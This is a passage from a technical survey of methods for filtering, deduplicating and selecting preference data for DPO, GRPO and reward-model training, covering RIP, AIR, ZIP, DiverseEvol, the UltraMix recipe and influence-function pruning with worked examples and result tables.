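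The choice of prompts explains most of the gain from filtering. When Yu and colleagues kept all 20,000 prompts but rejected the response at the 25th percentile instead of the worst one, the length-controlled win rate stayed about the same, at 48.2%.

The filter also worked on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts, each with two responses that people rated. Keeping half of the prompts raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2% to 34.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 26.8 to 35.0. The best version of the filter on this dataset used only the length of the rejected response. The trained model's answers became about 12% longer, but the length-controlled win rate should largely correct for this.

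### What RIP removes

GPT-4 and Llama-3.1 405B both judged 22.9% of the WildChat prompts to be low-quality. Typical examples were fragments of stories, film scripts or code with no question. Among the prompts that RIP kept, the share was 8.9%. By these figures, about 4,200 of the 15,500 removed prompts, or 27%, were low-quality. That is only slightly above the share in the whole collection, and most of the prompts RIP removes are acceptable by this standard. The judges missed some bad prompts, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

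Many of the prompts with large gaps were technical questions, for example about coding or software. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts are not necessarily bad, but suggest that they are not specific enough. The trained model's WildBench scores still rose in all five categories, including coding and math.

RIP also removed every prompt that GPT-4 or Llama-3.1 405B had refused to answer on safety grounds, 12.3% of the original collection. Refusals are short and score low, so they fail RIP's tests on the rejected response. Yu and colleagues suggest that removing these prompts could make the trained model safer, but they did not test its safety. The filter also removes examples from which a model could learn when to refuse.

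The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hard prompts hurt only weak models. RIP improved Llama-3.1 8B Instruct by 9.4 points, although Xiao and colleagues had found no gap between hard and other prompts for the same model. Llama-3.3 70B Instruct improved more, from 54.3% to 67.7%, when Yu and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to 40,000 prompts and kept 17,725. One likely reason for the difference is that WildChat contains raw user input, while UltraFeedback's prompts come from existing training and test datasets. Even a model capable enough to learn from difficult questions may gain nothing from some raw input, such as a fragment of a film script.

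Using the small model's responses to filter prompts for the 70-billion-parameter model also worked, with a win rate of 64.5%. This saves most of the compute needed to sample 32 responses for each of 40,000 prompts.

Yu and colleagues also used RIP to write new prompts. They showed Llama-3.1 8B Instruct eight prompts at a time and asked it for another in the same style. Training on 20,000 prompts written this way gave a win rate of 49.1% when the examples came from unfiltered WildChat and 53.6% when they came from the filtered prompts. Filtering the new prompts as well raised the win rate to 60.2% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 42.1.

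### Varying prompts, responses and scores separately

Better prompts often come with better responses and different scores, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies annotations (the scores), instructions (the prompts) and response pairs one at a time, holding the other two constant. The experiments use DPO on Tulu 3 8B, with responses from 17 open models that Llama-3.1 70B Instruct scored from 0 to 9.

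He and colleagues selected prompts by the variance in scores among five responses to each prompt, collected from different models. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave better results than those with higher variance on every benchmark, with a lead of 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. The low-variance prompts also beat prompts that two language models had rated as excellent, by 2.2 points on average. He and colleagues attribute this to the finer distinctions a model has to learn when the responses are similar in quality.

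Variance alone can't separate good prompts from bad ones, since five equally poor answers also have a low variance. He et al. found that, with the distribution of margins held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. This is partly a result about prompts, because a prompt can yield a high-scoring chosen response only if at least one model answered it well. It agrees with the findings on mean reward and on RIP's rejected responses.

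A margin of 2 or 3 points worked best, beating a margin of 1 by 1.3 points on average and a margin of 4 or more by 5.4. This is compatible with choosing prompts on which the scores vary little. A variance of 1.5 means a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the best and worst of five responses will typically be just under 3 points apart. Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 are therefore among the clearest available for such a prompt.

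He and colleagues also tested where the responses should come from. Pairing one response from Tulu with one from another model worked best, as long as either could be the chosen one. When the chosen response always came from another model and the rejected one from Tulu, the average score over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9. The reverse arrangement gave 23.4. Apparently, the model being trained can learn to recognize which model wrote a response instead of which response is better. This could also explain why one of Xiao and colleagues' remedies failed. For 40% of the prompts, they used chosen responses from Llama-3 70B and rejected ones from Tulu. They attributed the failure to the limits of the trained model's ability.

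The last experiment adds the improvements one at a time, always with 14,000 pairs.

| Training data | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.0 |
| Ordinary pairs, with the judge scoring two responses together | 40.4 |
| + judge scores one response at a time | 42.2 |
| + moderate margins | 42.6 |
| + high-scoring responses | 44.0 |
| + responses from Tulu and other models | 44.6 |
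| + low-variance prompts | 45.7 |

Selecting prompts adds 1.1 points, less than changing how the judge scores the responses does. The gains from these steps are much smaller than those in the separate experiments, because those experiments compare the best group of pairs with the worst. An ordinary collection already contains many high-scoring pairs, so removing the others adds 1.4 points rather than 9.4. He and colleagues tried the steps in only one order, so the gain from each step may depend on the steps before it.

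### Why hard problems help GRPO

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reach the opposite conclusion for GRPO. In GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

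Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step.

For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a group of G answers contains both correct and wrong ones with probability

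1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the chance that 8 answers include both correct and incorrect ones is 99% when p is 0.5, and 34% when p is either 0.05 or 0.95. Very hard and very easy problems are therefore equally likely to provide a useful training signal at the start. As the model improves on a hard problem, p moves towards 0.5, where nearly every group of answers is useful, while on an easy problem p moves towards 1, where no group is useful.

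Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the untrained model solved a problem, using 5 attempts for each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. They then trained on 10% of the problems, chosen in four ways. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
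| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The hardest problems worked best for all four models. They did far better than the easiest problems for every model except Llama, but only 1 to 5 points better than randomly chosen ones. Llama started with much lower accuracy, so it could still learn from even its easiest problems.

For Qwen3-4B, a group had mixed results in 34% of training steps on the hardest problems and 4% on the easiest, which supports the explanation. But that explanation can't be complete, because training on random problems worked better than training on medium ones for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, even though it produced mixed groups less often. A random sample contains some very hard problems and a wider range overall, and either could help.

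Training on the hardest problems also worked best on a second task, tracking objects as people swap them. This task had only 125 training problems, so each 10% subset contained about 12. Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems generalizes better to harder ones, based on 15 questions from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. With eight attempts per question, the model trained on hard problems solved 6 and the untrained model solved 5, which is no real evidence of better generalization.

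"Hard" in these experiments means hard but solvable. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail all five attempts in about a third of cases. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from problems it never solves, so the rule should fail on a dataset that is far too difficult.

DPO has no such safeguard. In self-play training, it always gets a best and a worst response, even if all five are poor, and it trains on the reward model's ranking of them. This may explain why hard prompts help less in that setting. But the cause could be the type of reward rather than the algorithm. A reward model's scores are almost never equal, so GRPO with a reward model would also train on small differences between poor answers, and it would magnify them by dividing by the scores' small standard deviation. The tasks also differ, since a math problem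 has one correct answer and many chat prompts have none. Running DPO on pairs of correct and wrong answers to the same math problems, sorted by success rate, would help separate these explanations.

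## Removing duplicates and selecting for diversity

The criteria so far score each pair or prompt by itself, so a selector that relies on them alone will keep both copies of a good pair. Removing duplicates and selecting for diversity both require comparing pairs with each other, but selecting for diversity also limits pairs that are similar without being identical. Removing exact copies takes little compute and is usually safe. There is less evidence that selecting for diversity produces better models, especially with DPO.

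### What counts as a duplicate

The simplest duplicate is the same prompt with the same two responses. If it appears twice because someone merged two overlapping datasets, the second copy adds no information and only doubles the pair's weight in training. But if two judges labelled the pair independently, the second label is new evidence. Gooding and Mansoor's summaries, for example, have 22 verdicts per pair, and it would be better to merge these into one estimate of the preference probability than to discard 21 of them.

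Prompts often repeat with different responses, and whether a repeated prompt counts as a duplicate depends on where its responses come from. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports about 6,000 duplicated prompts in the preference data of Tulu 3 but no duplicated pairs, because a large pool of models wrote the responses. In the paper's own experiments, a single model wrote all the chosen responses, so a repeated prompt would probably have given nearly the same pair again. The researchers therefore removed the repeats, which left 264,806 pairs.

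Two prompts can be the same request in different words, and a prompt can recur from an earlier stage of training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used only unique prompts that the starting model had not seen during supervised fine-tuning. After this and other filters, 4,603 prompts remained from Open Assistant 2, a collection by volunteers, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A training prompt may also appear in a test set, which makes the model look better than it is.

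### Many comparisons from one prompt

OpenAI had a problem with repeated prompts when building InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 9 responses give 36 pairs, and each response appears in 8 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because it trained on the same responses repeatedly.

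They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

loss for a prompt = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over the prompt's pairs. Each response now contributes to one update per pass instead of up to 8. The reward model stopped overfitting and became more accurate on held-out data. Training also took less compute, since the network had to process each response only once.

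A formula from survey statistics shows how little the extra pairs may add. If any two comparisons from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then m of them carry about as much information as

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent comparisons. For 36 pairs, this comes to 8 if ρ is 0.1 and just under 2 if ρ is 0.5.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open family of language models, found that adding pairs with new prompts to a DPO collection improved the model, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. Using all six possible pairs of the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, about 383,000 pairs, gave about the same average performance as using one pair per prompt, or 64,000. This is good evidence that one can drop five-sixths of such a collection with little loss in average performance. The comparison doesn't test whether additional responses to each prompt would help, because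 the six pairs only recombine the same four responses.

### Finding the copies

The simplest check for duplicates is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never do. A program computes the code of each prompt and drops any prompt whose code has already appeared. Because changing a single character changes the code, programs usually convert the text to lower case and strip punctuation and extra spaces before hashing.

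To catch near-copies, a program can compare short sequences of words. The usual measure is

overlap = number of sequences in both prompts / number of sequences in either prompt.

The table compares three prompts with "Write a short poem about autumn." The overlap is for sequences of two words.

| Prompt | Same hash after cleaning? | Overlap | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| write a short poem about autumn | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
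| Write a short poem about winter. | No | 0.67 | No |
| Compose a few lines of verse on the fall season. | No | 0 | Yes |

Hashing and word overlap both miss the paraphrase. Hashing correctly keeps the winter prompt, but word overlap may wrongly remove it. Math problems are even harder to deduplicate, because changing one number changes the answer but hardly affects the wording.

Embeddings can catch paraphrases. A program embeds each prompt, as Shen and colleagues did with responses, and treats two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. Suppose the autumn prompt has a similarity of 0.92 with its paraphrase and 0.88 with the winter prompt. A threshold of 0.9 then correctly removes the paraphrase and keeps the winter prompt. A threshold of 0.85 removes both, and one of 0.95 keeps both. The best threshold varies with the embedding model and the collection, so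 somebody has to read examples with similarities near the threshold.

Comparing every pair of the 264,806 prompts in the deduplicated Tulu 3 data would take 35 billion comparisons. For word overlap, MinHash avoids most of them. It applies a hash function to every word sequence in a prompt and keeps only the smallest code. The probability that two prompts have the same smallest code equals their overlap, so with 100 different hash functions, the autumn and winter prompts would match on about 67. A program can then look up prompts that share several codes and compare only those. For embeddings, one can group the vectors into clusters and compare only within each cluster.

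### Overlap with test sets

Developers use the same methods to look for training prompts that also appear in a test. *Tulu 3* found such overlap in several public datasets and released cleaned versions. Removing overlap with its safety tests cut 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat, 1.1% of the WildGuardMix dataset and 0.7% of WildJailbreak.

Even a small overlap between the training and test data matters when selectors differ by only a few points. Suppose 5% of the items in a reward-model test are also in the training data, and the model gets all of those right and 70% of the rest. Its measured accuracy is 71.5%, which is 1.5 points too high. A random 10% of the training data would contain only about a tenth of the leaked items, so the measured accuracy of a model trained on it would be only 0.15 points too high. The overlap therefore makes pruning look worse than it is.

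If a collection has six pairs per prompt and a researcher sets aside a random tenth of the pairs for testing, nearly all of the test pairs will consist of responses that also occur in the training data. Setting aside whole prompts avoids this overlap. For example, Zhao and Jun tested how well their reward models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts that did not occur in the pairs available for training.

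### Spreading the selection

Diversity selection aims for a subset that covers the whole range of a collection. Most methods start by embedding every item. One of them, farthest-point selection, then works as follows:

1. Select any item to start with.
2. For each remaining item, find the distance to the nearest selected item.
3. Select the item for which this distance is largest, and repeat from step 2.

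If five items lie at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line and the method starts at 0, it adds 10 and then 2. It picks near-copies only when nothing more distinct remains. But it also favours outliers, which in raw user data such as WildChat may well be the fragments of stories and code that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove.

The main alternative is clustering. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the items into k groups, each around a centre, and the developer then keeps some items from every group. Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, developed a version for images with captions. They keep more items from clusters that are spread out and far from their neighbours, as measured by

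complexity = (mean distance from the centre to the 20 nearest other centres) × (mean distance of the cluster's items to the centre).

The target share for cluster j is

exp(complexity of j / 0.1) / Σ exp(complexity of i / 0.1),

where the sum runs over all clusters. A cluster whose complexity is 0.1 higher gets 2.7 times as many places, regardless of its size, as long as it has enough items. Within each cluster, the method keeps the items farthest from the centre, which are the least typical.

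On a standard image-recognition test, this pipeline produced a model 1.1 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the full set, using 27.7% of the data and training compute. Part of the benefit came from how the pipeline balances the clusters. An earlier method used a fixed balancing rule, because removing typical images without balancing had left some classes with too few images. Replacing that rule with the complexity measure raised average performance on 38 tests from 48.6% to 49.8%. These results are for image-caption pairs, and the method might not help with preference pairs.

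Abbas and colleagues removed duplicates before clustering, which reduced 440 million examples to 277 million, because they had found that duplicates otherwise dominated the clusters. Suppose a cluster has three prompts at 0, 5 and 10 on a line. The centre is at 5, so the prompt at 5 is the most typical. If the prompt at 10 occurs eight times, the centre moves to 8.5 and the repeated prompt becomes the most typical. All eight copies are equally close to the centre, so a rule that removes typical items will remove them all, and a rule that keeps typical items will keep them all. The mean distance to the centre also falls from 3.3 to 2.4, so the cluster looks less varied and gets fewer places, although it contains the same three distinct prompts.

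### What to embed

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and two pairs can be similar in one of these texts but different in another. Selecting for diversity with prompt embeddings spreads the selection over topics, while using response embeddings spreads it over content and style. For reward models, there is a good argument for embedding the difference between the two responses.

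The argument is easiest to see for the reward models that Zhao and Jun train. Most of the network stays fixed and turns a prompt and response into a vector h(x, y). Only the last layer learns, and it computes

r(x, y) = θ · h(x, y),

where θ is a vector of weights. The margin is then

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = θ · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)].

The loss depends on the pair only through the difference in brackets, so two pairs with the same difference are duplicates for this reward model, even if their prompts are unrelated. The table gives a simplified example in which the difference has two numbers, one for politeness and one for correctness.

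| Pair | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooking | Polite, correct | Rude, correct | (1, 0) |
| B | Law | Polite, correct | Rude, correct | (1, 0) |
| C | Cooking | Polite, correct | Polite, wrong | (0, 1) |

A selector that embeds the prompts may keep A and B, in which case the reward model learns about politeness but not correctness. One that embeds the differences will always keep C and either A or B.

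Real embeddings may separate a long answer from a short one much more clearly than a right answer from a wrong one. If training updates the whole network, h also changes, and two pairs that start with the same difference can end up with different ones.

Wrong labels also cause a problem, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the difference vector. If a collection contains the same pair twice with opposite labels, the two copies have a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible. Farthest-point selection is therefore likely to keep both, so diversity selection on difference vectors needs some check on the labels first.

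Diversity can also guide how pairs are built. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), the researchers wanted pairs that differ in taste rather than quality. For each prompt, they took the 20 responses with the closest reward-model scores, embedded them, and grouped them into four clusters. They then picked the response in each cluster farthest from the other clusters' centres, and GPT-4 compared the four. The responses are varied, but the pairs have small explicit margins, and many selection rules for general preference data would discard them.

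The choice of embedding model also affects the results. Abbas and colleagues got better results with image embeddings from a model called DINOv2 than with embeddings of the captions or of image and caption combined. However, they had tuned the other settings for DINOv2, which may explain part of its lead.

### ZIP and DiverseEvol

There is little evidence that selecting for diversity helps reward models. In the most direct test, Qi and colleagues compared their small-margin method with two diversity methods designed for supervised fine-tuning.

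ZIP measures diversity by file compression, so it needs no language model. Compression programs save space by storing a repeated passage once and referring back to it. ZIP builds up a subset in several greedy steps, each time trying to keep a low

compression ratio = size before compression / size after compression.

A text of 1,000 bytes that compresses to 400 has a compression ratio of 2.5. Adding an exact copy doubles the original size but hardly changes the compressed size, so the ratio rises to almost 5. Random characters also compress badly, so a low ratio does not guarantee useful text.

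DiverseEvol uses farthest-point selection in rounds, and in each round it embeds the data with the current version of the model being trained. Qi and colleagues describe the two methods without specifying whether they applied them to the prompts, the responses or both.

The table compares the methods with random selection when each keeps 10% of the pairs. As before, the reward-model columns show overall accuracy on RewardBench, and the DPO columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, all in percent.

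| Collection | Reward model: ZIP | Reward model: DiverseEvol | Reward model: random | DPO: ZIP | DPO: DiverseEvol | DPO: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 72.8 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 18.7 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 72.9 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| RLHFlow | 76.1 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 18.6 |

For reward models, ZIP and DiverseEvol both beat random selection on all four collections, ZIP by 0.9 to 2.7 points and DiverseEvol by 0.5 to 1.7. On RLHFlow, ZIP also beat the full set by half a point. These overall scores don't match the plain averages of RewardBench's four sections. With plain averages, ZIP still beats random selection on all four collections, but DiverseEvol no longer does on UltraFeedback. ZIP helped most consistently on hard chat, where it beat random selection by 2 to 6 points. On reasoning, it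 did worse than random selection for two collections.

Neither method helped DPO. ZIP did better than random selection on two collections and worse on the other two. DiverseEvol did better on one and worse on three, and its average was 0.7 points lower. The results for the two tasks may differ because RewardBench covers safety and reasoning as well as chat, which gives a reward model trained on a wider range of pairs more chances to benefit, whereas AlpacaEval 2 contains only open-ended instructions. The difference could also be noise, since the win rates are so close together.

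The evidence is limited to one base model and one retention rate. Shen and colleagues' similarity filter adds little to it, because the filter compares the two responses within a pair rather than one pair with another. ZIP at least takes little compute to try. DiverseEvol is harder to use on large collections, since Qi and colleagues estimate that its running time grows with the square of the number of pairs.

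### A recipe that combines the criteria

Developers can combine deduplication and balancing with the criteria from earlier sections. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open DPO collections and built a smaller one from them. The largest of the five was TuluDPO, the preference data of Tulu 3, with 272,898 pairs. The others were UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, a mixture of 44,218 pairs called ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs, which contrasts 55,000 pieces of working code with deliberately buggy versions.

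Llama-3.3 70B rated the quality and difficulty of each prompt and assigned it to one of 12 task categories. The reward model FsfairX scored both responses. It agreed with the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs in every collection except the code one, where agreement was higher. Some of the disagreements will be the reward model's own mistakes.

The recipe has four steps:

1. Keep a pair if its prompt is of good or excellent quality and more than "very easy", and if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.
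2. In each collection, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For the code collection, keep only the top fifth.
3. Hash the prompts. If a prompt occurs more than once, keep the pair whose chosen response scores highest. This leaves about 170,000 pairs.
4. Add back pairs from tasks that need more data: first 17,000 math and code pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, with a lower standard for prompt quality.

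The final collection, UltraMix, has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Since 81% of UltraMix's pairs come from TuluDPO, it is largely a filtered version of TuluDPO.

Step 3 is necessary because TuluDPO already includes many UltraFeedback prompts, with different responses. Djuhera and colleagues argue that the responses differ mostly in style, so one pair per prompt is enough. *Tulu 3* supports this with its finding that extra pairs for the same prompts don't help. Djuhera and colleagues' written description puts deduplication before balancing, as here, but their printed algorithm puts it last. In that order, duplicates count towards a category's share during balancing, so the share may be too small once they are removed.

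Balancing was necessary because the first filters removed more of some tasks than others. The paper gives two task breakdowns that don't agree. In one, information-seeking prompts fall from 49% of TuluDPO to 29% of the 170,000 pairs, and in the other they fall from 38% to 31%. The share of reasoning prompts also falls in both breakdowns.

The table shows average scores, in percent, on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math, code and instruction-following. One row is for a simpler filter that only drops the TuluDPO pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

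| DPO training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO without disputed pairs | roughly 200,000 | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix before balancing | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| + math and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| + information-seeking and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. The improvement is consistent, but its cause is less clear. Before balancing, the full set of filters did no better than dropping only the disputed pairs, though it left fewer pairs to train on. The rest of the gain came from adding pairs back, and the researchers chose what to add after seeing which benchmark scores had fallen. They did not train on a random 190,000 pairs from TuluDPO, so we can't tell how much of the original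 collection could have been removed at random without lowering performance.

The gain from the last 3,000 pairs is surprisingly large, given that they make up less than 2% of the data. Scores rose for all eight models. The reported composition suggests that something else changed too. The number of pairs from UltraFeedback fell by about 8,800 between the last two versions, although the recipe only adds pairs at that stage. Perhaps the researchers deduplicated again and kept different copies.

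UltraMix shortened DPO training for the Llama model from 11 GPU hours to 8. These figures exclude annotation, which meant running a 70-billion-parameter judge on more than 400,000 prompts. The annotations are public, so other developers can reuse them.

Djuhera and colleagues also compare UltraMix with RIP, Yu and colleagues' prompt filter, but they mistakenly reverse its criterion, keeping pairs with a large reward gap, whereas RIP keeps prompts with a small one. Their comparison therefore tests selection for large margins. On HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled collection, keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps lowered the average score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Dropping only the disputed pairs raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. The large-gap subset was smaller, and without a random subset of the same size, it is unclear whether the large gaps or the loss of data lowered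 the scores.

Djuhera and colleagues tested partial versions of the recipe to find out which steps matter. Llama scored 53.3% when they filtered only by prompt quality, 51.7% when they filtered only by the reward model's agreement, and 52.9% when they used every step except the agreement filter. All three scores are below TuluDPO's 54.0%, and Qwen's results followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the steps work only in combination, but the agreement filter did raise the score when they applied it to TuluDPO alone. The partial recipes draw on all five collections, four of which gave worse results than TuluDPO, so the source of the pairs may matter more than the missing steps.

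None of these experiments isolates the effect of deduplication. Within TuluDPO it would probably make little difference, since only about 6,000 prompts repeat. It could matter more when collections are merged. *Tulu 3* took 41,635 prompts from UltraFeedback, so anyone who combines TuluDPO and UltraFeedback without deduplicating will include most of those prompts twice. Training on the merged collection with and without the repeats would test the effect directly.

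## Selecting by measured influence on held-out preferences

Margins, difficulty and diversity are indirect signs that a pair will be useful. The direct test is to train the model with and without the pair and compare the loss on held-out pairs. Testing every pair in a collection of 50,000 would take 50,001 training runs, and the effect of one pair would be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. An influence function instead estimates the effect from the gradients of a single trained model. The best pruning results so far come from a method that drops the pairs with the highest estimated benefit as well as those with the lowest.

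### The formula

Suppose that training has found the weights θ with the lowest average loss over n pairs. If one pair d then gets a little extra weight ε in that average, the best θ moves slightly. Frank Hampel worked out how far in 1974, in robust statistics, and Koh and Liang applied the result to neural networks in 2017:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d),

where ℓ(d) is the loss on the pair and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of the held-out loss L_val, the average loss on a validation set of held-out pairs, gives the influence:

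influence of d = ∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Removing the pair corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it raises the held-out loss by about influence/n. A positive influence therefore means the pair helps. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which traces individual predictions back to training examples, also counts helpful examples as positive. Many other papers put a minus sign in front, so positive means harmful.

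### Two pairs

For example, a reward model might score only politeness and correctness, each with a weight of 1. In pair A, the chosen response is one unit more polite than the rejected one, and in pair B it is one unit more correct, so both pairs have a margin of 1. The validation set contains a single pair, whose chosen response is one unit better on both counts, for a margin of 2.

The gradient of the loss on a pair is −σ(−margin) times the difference between its responses. Without the Hessian, A and B therefore have the same influence, σ(−2) · σ(−1) = 0.12 × 0.27 = 0.03. Now suppose 80% of the training pairs are about politeness, like A, and only 20% are about correctness, like B. The loss then curves four times as sharply in the politeness direction, because four times as many pairs depend on that weight. Including the Hessian makes B four times as influential as A.

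| Training pair | Influence without the Hessian | Influence with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct label | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| B, correct label | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| A, wrong label | −0.09 | −0.55 |
| B, wrong label | −0.09 | −2.22 |

A wrong label reverses the sign of a pair's influence and increases its size, because the model's ranking disagrees with the label, which makes the pair's gradient larger. The example assumes that 27% of the labels of each kind are wrong, which makes a weight of 1 the best fit. In a collection of 10,000 pairs, removing one correctly labelled copy of B would raise the held-out loss by only 0.00008.

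### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every trained weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to train a reward model from Llama-3 8B, which left 42 million weights to train. The reward model's Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

The crudest remedy is to leave out the Hessian, as in the middle column of the table, so that the influence becomes the dot product of two gradients, known as gradient similarity. The conjugate gradient method keeps the Hessian but never computes the full matrix. It refines an estimate of H⁻¹∇L_val step by step, and each step needs only the product of H and one vector. DataInf replaces H⁻¹ with an average of inverses that are easy to compute, each taken from a matrix built from the gradient of one training pair.

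Storing the gradients is also a problem, since Min and colleagues would have needed 15.6 terabytes for 100,000 pairs. They flipped the signs of random entries in each gradient, shuffled the entries and summed them in groups, which shortened each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000 while roughly preserving the dot products. This reduced storage to 24 gigabytes. Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and calculating influence took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for ordinary DataInf. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the DataInf scores.

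### Pruning TL;DR

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) used the conjugate gradient method to prune data for a reward model. To save compute, they dropped the TL;DR pairs in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens, which left about 8,500 pairs. They also removed the Reddit posts, so the reward model had to judge the summaries without seeing what they summarized. They trained 1.2 million LoRA weights on top of Llama-3.2 1B and calculated each training pair's average influence on 100 validation pairs. They then removed the pairs with the most harmful influence and retrained from the original checkpoint.

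Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, the best result at any retention rate. Removing 15% left accuracy about the same as with the full set. Pruning by gradient similarity did about as well as removing random pairs. The test set had 1,000 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 points either way. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias acknowledge that the improvement over the full set is not statistically significant.

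They also removed the pairs scored as most helpful, to check whether the scores measure anything real. Gradient similarity worked better in this test. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked highest reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at roughly 56%.

In Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's rankings, influence and gradient similarity agreed strongly on the worst pairs, but their agreement on the best pairs was near chance. This contradicts the paper's explanation of when the Hessian matters. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that it matters for finding harmful pairs but not helpful ones, because the loss is nearly flat around the helpful ones and the Hessian is close to the identity matrix. If so, both methods would pick the same helpful pairs. Because the methods agreed on the worst pairs, removing these should have produced similar reward models,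 so the apparent advantage of influence over gradient similarity at 10% may be noise.

### Pairs of medium influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, found that pairs with the highest influence can also do harm. They leave out the Hessian, and for DPO the influence becomes

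influence of d = β² σ(−margin of d) · average over v of [σ(−margin of v) (g_v · g_d)],

where v runs over the validation pairs, the margins are implicit ones, and g = ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) is the direction in which a pair pushes the model.

They took 5,000 training, 3,000 validation and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback and trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2 1B with DPO for five passes. After each pass, they calculated the influence of every training pair, sorted the pairs into thirds, and continued training a copy of the model on each third:

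- **Lowest influence:** the test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- **Medium influence:** the test loss fell steadily and the average margin grew.
- **Highest influence:** the average margin kept growing, but the test loss fell at first and then rose.

The last result is possible, even though a larger margin means a lower loss on any single pair, because the DPO loss flattens out at wide margins. If two test pairs both have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If training moves one to 6 and the other to −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest-influence pairs make the model overfit, widening the margins of a few pairs while reducing those of many others.

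They blame the validation set, whose labels imperfectly reflect what people prefer. Errors in its gradient add noise to the influence scores, especially for pairs with large gradients, so the top of the ranking is unreliable. This explains why the top pairs are less useful than their scores suggest, but not why they would do harm.

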